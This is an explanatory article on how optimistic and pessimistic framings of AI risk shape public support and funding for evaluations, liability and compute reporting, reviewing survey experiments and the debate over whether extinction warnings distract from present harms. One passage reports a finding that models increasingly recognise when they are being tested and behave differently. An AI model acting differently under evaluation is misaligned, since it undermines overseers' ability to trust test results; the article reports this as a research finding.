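# How optimistic and pessimistic framings of AI risk affect which safety measures get support and money

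## The framings, the safety measures and the ways a message could affect funding

Framing means choosing which side of a subject to show an audience. A politician can present the same bill on artificial intelligence (AI) as protection against machines that nobody controls, as a remedy for people already harmed by faulty software, or as a burden on a growing industry. Political scientists study whether that choice changes what people believe and do. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, advocates, companies and governments have described AI in very different terms while arguing about which safety measures to adopt and who should pay for them.

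The term "AI safety" already involves some framing. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision, a breach of privacy or a terrorist attack. It finds that researchers often reserve the label for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias or misinformation as marginal. The wider meaning is more useful for comparing messages, because under the narrower one a warning about discrimination would not be about safety.

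### Three frames

A catastrophe frame presents AI mainly as a possible cause of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement names no law, test or budget, so a person could sign it and still oppose every measure then under discussion. A frame is a matter of emphasis, and many messages mix several. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), for example, its director, Dan Hendrycks,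 also listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

A present-harm frame focuses on harms that people already experience from AI, such as job loss, bias, fraud or danger to children. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They regard extinction as an imaginary danger and accuse AI companies of using it to misdirect regulators. Researchers call this accusation the distraction hypothesis. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* reported similar complaints that corporate warnings distract from environmental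 destruction and the exploitation of labour.

An opportunity frame presents AI mainly through its benefits, such as growth, health or national strength. US Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit on 11 February 2025, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He contrasted this with AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The White House kept that tone in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, highlights the plan's promise of "a new golden age of human flourishing".

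The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" don't show which dangers people worry about. Hanna and Bender, for example, are pessimists who want regulators to ignore extinction. Members of the public also seem to distinguish existential risks from immediate ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used factor analysis, which tests which survey answers rise and fall together, and found that answers about the two kinds of risk formed separate groups.

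Optimism about AI does not determine a person's view of regulation either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects extraordinary benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may take over the building of better AI. One executive's essay does not show what the public thinks, but *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data from the European Union, found that among respondents who saw AI as an opportunity, support for legal rules depended on how they judged the content of current policy. This is a correlation, so it does not show whether an optimistic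 message would have changed anyone's answer.

Some survey designers now measure people's expectations of AI separately from their support for regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents say whether they think AI will affect them for better or worse, then see pairs of imaginary regulations, which they choose between and rate. One regulation in a pair may aim to protect people against AI harms and the other to strengthen innovation. A respondent can therefore report both high hopes for AI and strong support for a protective rule.

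### Evaluations, liability and compute reporting

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. Testers may give the model a fixed set of tasks and score the results, or they may try to get around its safeguards as an attacker would, which is known as red-teaming. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such a test can check whether a chatbot will produce hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical, so evaluations can address both present and future harms. A legal duty to test may not cover both, depending on how it is drafted. Anthropic (2026), in a framework written mainly for the US government, proposes compulsory tests for only four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A law based on this proposal would not require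 tests for bias.

Developers pay for their own tests, and governments pay for public testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a network of such bodies, founded in November 2024, that works on the science of testing. Outside evaluators are harder to fund, because one that depends on fees from the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic proposes funding them through government money or a common industry fund, and having public agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. More money would not automatically make tests more informative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, note that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide on releases. They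 also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Liability is the legal responsibility of a developer or user for damage that an AI system causes. It requires no tests or reports in advance. Someone who suffers damage can sue, and if the court agrees, the responsible party pays compensation. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Defendants and their insurers bear most of the cost, while claimants and the taxpayers who fund the courts bear a smaller part. (A civil penalty, by contrast, is a fine that a firm pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed.) Liability suits harms with an identifiable victim, such as a person whom a chatbot has defamed. It also applies to future disasters, but less reliably, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and nobody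 would be left to sue after human extinction. Liability can also conflict with the other measures, since a firm that has passed every compulsory test may ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Under Anthropic's framework, compliance with a federal testing law should give no immunity from claims under state law.

Compute reporting requires companies to tell a government about training runs or data centres above a set amount of computing power. Training, the process of building a model from data, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists what governments can ask for: notice before a very large training run, information about physical and computer security, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. Companies must pay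 to keep and file these records, and the government must pay officials who can understand them. The burden is light because few firms can carry out such runs, and they can do so only once or twice a year.

Laws and proposals often use one of two thresholds for training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on further duties (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). American rules and proposals have more often used 10²⁶. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the lower threshold in April 2025 and two exceeded the higher. Because training runs keep growing, they forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028,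 and 45 to 148 the higher (90% intervals). Fixed thresholds would then cover many more than a handful of models. A threshold that moved with the largest training run to date would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, on their median forecast.

Computing power is only a rough sign of danger. Better data and algorithms can make a model more capable without a larger training run, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. The figures also come from the companies themselves, and no government has an independent technical means of checking them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Compute reporting is less useful for present harms. A face-recognition program that sends police to the wrong door may have needed a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP,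 and it would not appear in any compute report. Of the three measures, compute reporting is most closely tied to the most powerful models and to the dangers that a catastrophe frame stresses.

### What counts as funding

Money for safety measures can come from public budgets, as when a parliament funds a testing body, from grants by foundations and individual donors, or from companies that voluntarily fund their own test teams. Laws can also require firms to spend money on safety. If a statute obliges a developer to hire an outside evaluator and publish a risk report every six months, the developer pays, and the sum appears in no government budget. A state that passed such a law could cut its own safety spending and still increase the total that society spends on evaluations.

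Grants and budgets are least useful for judging a message's effect on liability rules. People can sue without anyone first setting up an agency or awarding a grant, so a campaign that won stronger liability rules might leave almost no mark in public accounts or donors' records. Its financial effect would appear in settlements, insurance premiums and the precautions that companies took to avoid both.

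### From message to money

The political route from a message to funding has the most steps. The message changes what people believe about AI, which changes the policies they prefer. Some of them then sign a petition, contact a representative or vote accordingly, which political scientists call mobilisation. Legislators respond by passing a law, and that law or a later budget changes what gets funded.

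A message's effect can weaken at any of these links. Suppose a message persuades 10 of every 100 people who see it that AI could escape human control. If this leads three of the ten to favour compulsory evaluations, and one of the three writes to a legislator, the message has produced one letter for every 100 people who saw it. Much also depends on salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others. A voter may favour evaluations and still choose a candidate because of housing prices. A message that people find alarmist can even reduce trust in its sender or harden opposition to what the sender wants, which researchers call backlash.

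There is some evidence of such losses. In the European survey data behind *Understanding support for AI regulation*, people who were more interested in AI or looked for information about it knew more about EU rules, but this did not translate directly into support for those rules. At a later stage, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported in late November 2026 that worries about AI were growing in the United States while legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. Stanton added that this could change once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

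A message can also affect funding without first changing public opinion or law. A wealthy donor who reads a frightening essay can make a grant the same week, and a company can enlarge its test team because its own managers have become worried. Timing alone doesn't establish that a message caused a change in funding. When a new government changes how it talks about AI and cuts its safety budget in the same year, the new language may have caused the cut, or the election may have led to both.

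### How researchers test a frame

A randomised survey experiment is the cleanest way to separate the effect of a message from other influences. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask them all the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior opinions, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the message. That difference is a framing effect. A control group reads no message, or one on an unrelated subject, and provides a baseline. Without it, researchers could find a difference between readers of a hopeful text and readers of a frightening one but not know which text had changed people's answers.

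Hoes and Gilardi tested framings of AI in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to minimize differences in style between the groups' texts.

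Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered the work, recording beforehand which hypotheses they would test and how. Preregistration stops researchers from searching the finished data for a striking result and presenting it as the one they had looked for. But even if all 69 of their registered hypotheses were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. They therefore also report results with a stricter correction for the number of tests.

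Such experiments are good evidence that a message has an effect, but weaker evidence of how large that effect would be in a real campaign. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender but were not fully representative of either country. Participants also read a few headlines only once, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months while opponents respond to it.

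Many results are given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 50% of a control group supports compulsory evaluations and 55% of those who read a warning do, the framing effect is five percentage points, although support has grown by 10%. To learn whether a frame changes priorities among measures, researchers have to ask about several measures in the same experiment. A warning that raised support for evaluations and for liability by five points each would leave their order unchanged. If it instead added eight points to evaluations and one to liability, the difference would be a frame-by-measure effect, and could put evaluations ahead of a measure that people had preferred.

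## Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues 2025) summarises a further objection from the editorial, that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and leaves other people out.

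Hanna and Bender are more concerned with regulators. In their Scientific American essay, printed as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", they accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless and criticise for hinting at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real threats.

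The complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 commentary by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and to a long-standing worry that misguided fears about AI divert resources. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed the appeal of the stories. One humanities scholar said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic journal article, similarly argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats and from the fair sharing of AI's benefits.

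### Concern, political attention and money

One version of the distraction hypothesis is that a person who reads that AI may end humanity will then care less about present harms, such as a biased hiring program. A survey experiment can test this directly.

Concern can also mean political attention. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors point out that institutions have finite attention and resources, and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. A parliamentary committee could therefore spend its hearings on rogue AI even though voters, and perhaps its own members, remained just as worried about bias.

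Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes existential risk seriously, but advises policymakers and researchers to give most of their time and energy to more urgent risks while resources are shrinking. A funder could accept that advice without believing that warnings of catastrophe had misled anyone.

*Nature*'s editors, like Hanna and Bender, wrote mainly about politics and regulation, but the best experimental evidence is about individual concern. It can refute a claim about what newspaper readers think without testing much of the critics' complaint.

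### The three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran their first study on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, their second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and their third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one study. Participants read five headlines, or none in the control group, and then rated statements about what AI might do.

The rating questions changed between studies. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a described problem. They called this measure "capability", but came to suspect that the question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether the problem would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three measures in Study 3.

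The table shows the changes that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the catastrophe frame, in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the frame had no effect. The adjusted p-value corrects for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
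| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
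| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines changed views about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. For present harms, six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

One exception, in Study 2, makes the hypothesis harder to dismiss. People who had read about existential risk thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred. The fall of 0.42 points was larger than any other change on the ten-point scales, though its adjusted p-value was 0.001 above the usual threshold for significance. Critics would predict such an effect, since an unfair loan decision may look minor compared with the end of the world. But the same readers, if anything, rated present harms as more likely, so their overall concern may not have fallen.

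Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate of +0.11 (p = 0.45) implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one. The same rough calculation rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points in each of the study's other two ten-point ratings of present harms.

Even so, the two impact results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the studies differed in ways that could matter. Half of the Study 2 sample was British. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas those in Study 3 rated them all. The control group in Study 3 therefore read several statements about existential risk in the questionnaire itself, which may have narrowed the gap between it and the people who had read the headlines, though nobody has tested this explanation.

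In Study 3, participants considered AI less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and existential harm less likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the existential statements literally. Some may not have, or a ten-point scale may leave too little room to distinguish a serious harm from an unlimited one. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

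### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their three studies, including support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign one and, in Study 2, support for AI governance and policies. The article's main text gives no results for the petition or policy outcomes, and Study 3 did not measure them. The published conclusion therefore covers beliefs but not whether a warning changes demand for regulation.

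Participants also ranked the risks by impact in the first two studies, and by likelihood in the second. Those rankings are missing from the main text too. They would have been a harder test than the ratings, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten but can rank one first only by placing the others lower. Ranking is closer to the choice facing a minister who can introduce one bill or a foundation that can award one grant.

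The coefficients appear to be differences from the control group, which read no headlines. In a newspaper, though, an article about extinction often replaces another article. If an editor has room for one story about AI and drops the one about wrongful arrests, readers may never learn of the arrests. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about present harms. The main text includes neither this comparison nor coefficients for the reverse effect, which is whether news about present harms makes people less worried about extinction.

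Months of repeated coverage might also affect readers differently than a single reading does, either because they grow numb or because they start to take "AI risk" to mean mainly extinction.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the experiments. The closest recent work is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. A talk gives people much more exposure than five headlines do. But the survey measured how large people thought the existential risk was, how confident they were in their answers and how much priority they gave to reducing that risk, so it can't show whether they became less concerned about jobs or bias.

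### Whether worries about AI rise together

Some opponents of the distraction hypothesis believe that warnings of catastrophe increase concern about present harms. On this view, a reader who learns one reason to distrust AI companies becomes more willing to believe the next. Swoboda and colleagues give a version of this argument, in which extinction is such a large danger, and could come about in so many ways, that thinking about it leads people to consider other risks too.

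Surveys find that people who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI development, including a robot recommending their cancer treatment, the loss of a satisfying job and fraud by AI-generated phone calls. The answers formed a single scale with an alpha of 0.87, where alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and has a maximum of 1. For eight questions, this value corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two answers.

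This is a good reason to doubt that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. If they did, those most worried about fraud should tend to be less worried about something else. The same evidence gives weaker support to the idea that one worry causes another, because people who are anxious or distrustful in general will score high on all eight questions, and a new warning about extinction might not change their view of phone fraud at all. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks form separate factors, which is compatible with either explanation because separate factors can still be correlated.

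Their experiments are a better test, and they give the complement argument only modest support. Study 1 found a clear rise in how capable people thought AI was of causing present harms, but it used the question that the researchers later judged to be muddled. In Study 3 the estimates were all positive but small, and none passed the adjusted threshold. For individual concern, then, the data are stronger evidence against a large distraction effect than for a spillover.

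*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, covers a survey of thousands of AI researchers, a group that has heard a great deal about extinction. Existential risk did not make their top ten concerns, and only 3% were most worried about it, so years of prominent warnings had not displaced all their other concerns. But the survey has no comparison group of researchers who never heard the warnings, so it can't show whether present harms would have ranked even higher without them.

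### Replies from philosophers

Price's reply to *Nature* rests on a rule of risk management rather than on any of this evidence. Price calls the rule "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* had nothing like the expertise to show that the danger fell below such a limit.

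If Price is right, a warning that moved some attention from bias to extinction might not be a distraction. Calling it one implies that the attention went to the wrong place, which depends on how large each danger is. Hanna and Bender regard extinction by AI as a fantasy, so for them almost any time spent on it is wasted. Price gives no estimate of the probability, but notes that the figures others have claimed are far from tiny, which under the rule is enough to take the danger seriously. No experiment on headlines could settle this disagreement, because the two sides could accept every number in the table above and still disagree about what regulators should do.

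Price also asks why society should not care about both kinds of risk, since AI governance has to deal with both. Decisions made now can limit the choices available later. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and takes this as a reason for short-term and long-term researchers to work together. Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. But the degree of overlap between problems varies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias and toxic language from training data may be a priority on some accounts of current risk and useless on some accounts of existential risk. On those accounts, money spent on this task would address only current risk.

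### Political attention and money

Swoboda and colleagues then test the political form of the hypothesis, which they reconstruct as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, allows companies to steer debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future systems. The second is that these effects distract from harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so they check whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

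On investment, they cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. On executives, they reply that powerful industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. On politicians, they point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that Britain's 2023 AI safety summit emphasised existential risk, but consider this natural for an international meeting about global dangers.

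These replies weaken the claim that present harms dropped off the agenda. They don't establish that warnings of catastrophe took nothing from it. A government can pass three laws on deepfakes and might have passed five if its officials had not been busy with frontier models. Nobody can observe that other history, and Swoboda and colleagues offer no estimate of it. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That is worth knowing, though it doesn't make the reasoning any worse.)

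Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, was originally on the critics' side. He co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which objected that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change had stronger claims. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in 2025, he publicly admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinion from the coalitions that influence policy, but judged that events had not borne out the fear about coalitions either. In his view, people working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts since the Biden order, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

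That unwillingness may itself do harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe how the perceived conflict between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" affects whether people in AI development and governance can trust each other and collaborate. If they are right, the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms could divide possible allies even where it is false.

There is less evidence about money. Swoboda and colleagues cite data from 2023 showing that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding after extinction became a public topic, and that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady. Interest in AI overall was rising at the time, so steady searches could hide a shrinking share of attention. Continued funding is also hard to interpret, because an organisation may receive as much as before while a growing amount of new money goes to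 its rivals.

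## How optimistic and pessimistic messages change demand for regulation

A message can change what people believe about AI without changing what they want governments to do. Hoes and Gilardi's published conclusion covers only beliefs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the link from belief to policy preference in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy what policies they wanted. Most had first read a political speech about AI. The pessimism in this experiment is about jobs. In the gloomiest speech, the politician warns of unemployment and falling wages, a present-harm frame, and never mentions extinction.

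### Three speeches by an invented politician

The survey ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 2,773 participants to read an optimistic speech, 2,650 a pessimistic one and 2,691 a balanced one. The other 3,304 formed the control group and read no speech.

In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the same politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and included both sets of predictions and both promises. Because every speech combined predictions with promises, the results can't show which of the two changed people's answers.

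Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points (p < 0.001) and the balanced speech raised it by 4.0 (p = 0.001). The optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 (p = 0.033).

The fall after the optimistic speech is the least certain of these results. The estimates adjust for age, education, occupation and other traits, and a simpler test without these adjustments gives a p-value of 0.095. Among the 10,877 participants who passed an attention check, the fall was only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The rise after the pessimistic speech holds up in both analyses.

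The estimates behind the average also differ widely between countries. The optimistic speech cut demand for intervention by 5.7 points in the United States and 2.4 in Germany, and made almost no difference in Italy. The pessimistic speech raised demand by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country. But a rough calculation from their estimates suggests that chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between Italy and Germany for the pessimistic speech only about once in a hundred times. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because that gap is the widest of several one could test. Even so, a campaigner in Germany still has reason to be wary of relying on the three-country average.

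Because the question uses the word "intervene", it measures support for government action of any kind, not just for safety rules. A participant who wanted subsidies for AI companies could truthfully answer yes, and the optimistic politician also promised to intervene, in support of the technology.

Participants also wrote two arguments for or against intervention, which Battiston and colleagues sorted with a language model. The pessimistic speech made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, and the optimistic speech made them 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market argument. Both changes are much larger than the changes in demand for intervention. Readers may have learned new arguments without changing their conclusion. They may also have been repeating what they had just read, since they had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

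### Support for particular policies

The participants next saw nine policies and chose as many as they liked. Support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation rose by 3.3 points after the optimistic speech and 3.6 after the balanced one, but barely changed after the pessimistic one. Readers of the pessimistic speech were more likely to favour a tax on firms that use robots than readers of the optimistic one (p < 0.001). Neither group differed clearly from the control group on that tax in the simpler tests, so it is hard to tell whether the pessimistic speech raised support or the optimistic one lowered it.

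These effects vary with both the framing and the measure, and they run in the expected direction. The results for the other policies were more surprising. All three speeches slightly increased support for constraints on technology companies, redistribution, and education and training. Among participants who passed the attention check, support rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points for the constraints, just under 3 points for redistribution and 3.3 to 5.7 points for education and training. Even the optimistic speech increased support for these policies, although if anything it reduced demand for intervention in general.

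One explanation is that any speech about AI reminds people that governments could do something about it. Another is that some people gave up at the comprehension quiz, which only those who read a speech had to pass. Younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to drop out at that point. Those who stayed may be more patient people who consider a long list carefully and tick more boxes.

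Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, gender, education, income and employment, and their results held, but this cannot correct for differences in patience. They also tried excluding participants who made three or more mistakes in the quiz, and the optimistic speech's apparent effect on support for education grew to 8.1 points. The control group took no quiz, so this removed careless readers only from the speech group. Some of the general rise could therefore come from who remained in the study, although nobody has measured how much.

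The list of policies also limits what the experiment can show about AI safety. The regulation option covered privacy, mass data collection, face recognition and the spread of personal information, on social media as well as in AI. Battiston and colleagues combined it with a proposal to break up large technology companies. None of the nine options proposed evaluations, liability rules or compute reporting.

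Telling people how likely job loss is in their own occupation may also change their views on redistribution in a way that a general speech about the economy does not. The three speeches made no significant difference to how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs to AI or automation. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were responding more to the fortunes of society than to their own. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts that the workers preferred.

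*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and uses separate indices to measure their support for AI-specific regulation and for general redistribution. Researchers can therefore check whether a message that increases support for one also increases support for the other.

### Willingness to sign a petition

Saying that politicians should act takes little effort, so Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one matching each of the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced speeches. Participants could pick one or decline.

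The optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign any petition, by 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively. Most of the drop after the optimistic speech was in signatures on the pessimistic petition, while nearly all of the drop after the balanced speech was in signatures on the optimistic one. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect on signing, although it raised demand for intervention the most.

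No speech increased willingness to sign in the sample as a whole, which is a fairer summary than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. The subtitle fits two of the speeches better than the third. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, but Battiston and colleagues examined more than a dozen subgroups, and a few striking results are likely to appear by chance among that many.

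Optimists were reluctant to sign even the petition that matched their view. In a later survey, participants, including those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected the balanced and pessimistic petitions to attract the most signatures. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this explains why an optimistic speech did not mobilise optimists, who may have seen little point in signing a petition they expected to attract less support.

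Around 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one through the link at the end of the survey. Of the roughly 320 who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the speeches, so the experimental results cover only what people said they would do. The results also do not carry over easily to warnings about extinction, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes as a poor basis for a civil-society movement.

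### The role of prior beliefs

Before showing anyone a speech, Battiston and colleagues asked participants to write a short opinion on how AI and automation were affecting work. They classed 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The rest gave no clear view.

The speeches mostly affected people who disagreed with them. The optimistic speech reduced support for intervention only among participants who had started out pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced speeches raised concern about job losses mainly among those who had started out optimistic. The drop in willingness to sign a petition came from people without a clear view.

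The speeches drew opponents towards the middle, but supporters' views had little room to strengthen, which would discourage a politician hoping to rally committed supporters. Battiston and colleagues argue that this pattern helps explain why parties, which look for subjects that divide voters sharply, have not made AI a defining issue. They collected their data in 2024. AI was much more prominent in the American elections of November 2026, so voters may now hold firmer views that a single speech would not shift as easily.

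Average effects can also mislead when people start with different beliefs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labour market. The information reduced their worries, but it raised demand for policy among some people and lowered it among others, depending on what they had previously believed about the future of work. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that nobody noticed a message, or that it moved two large groups in opposite directions.

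### Messages about AI and the environment

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about energy rather than jobs. They assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Participants given a positive text read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies and low-carbon power. Those given a negative text read that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. Two of the texts cited a scientist and two cited a news article, but the source made very little difference to the results.

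The texts strongly affected beliefs. On a scale from −100 to +100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. The positive texts raised this average by 20.5 points and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4.

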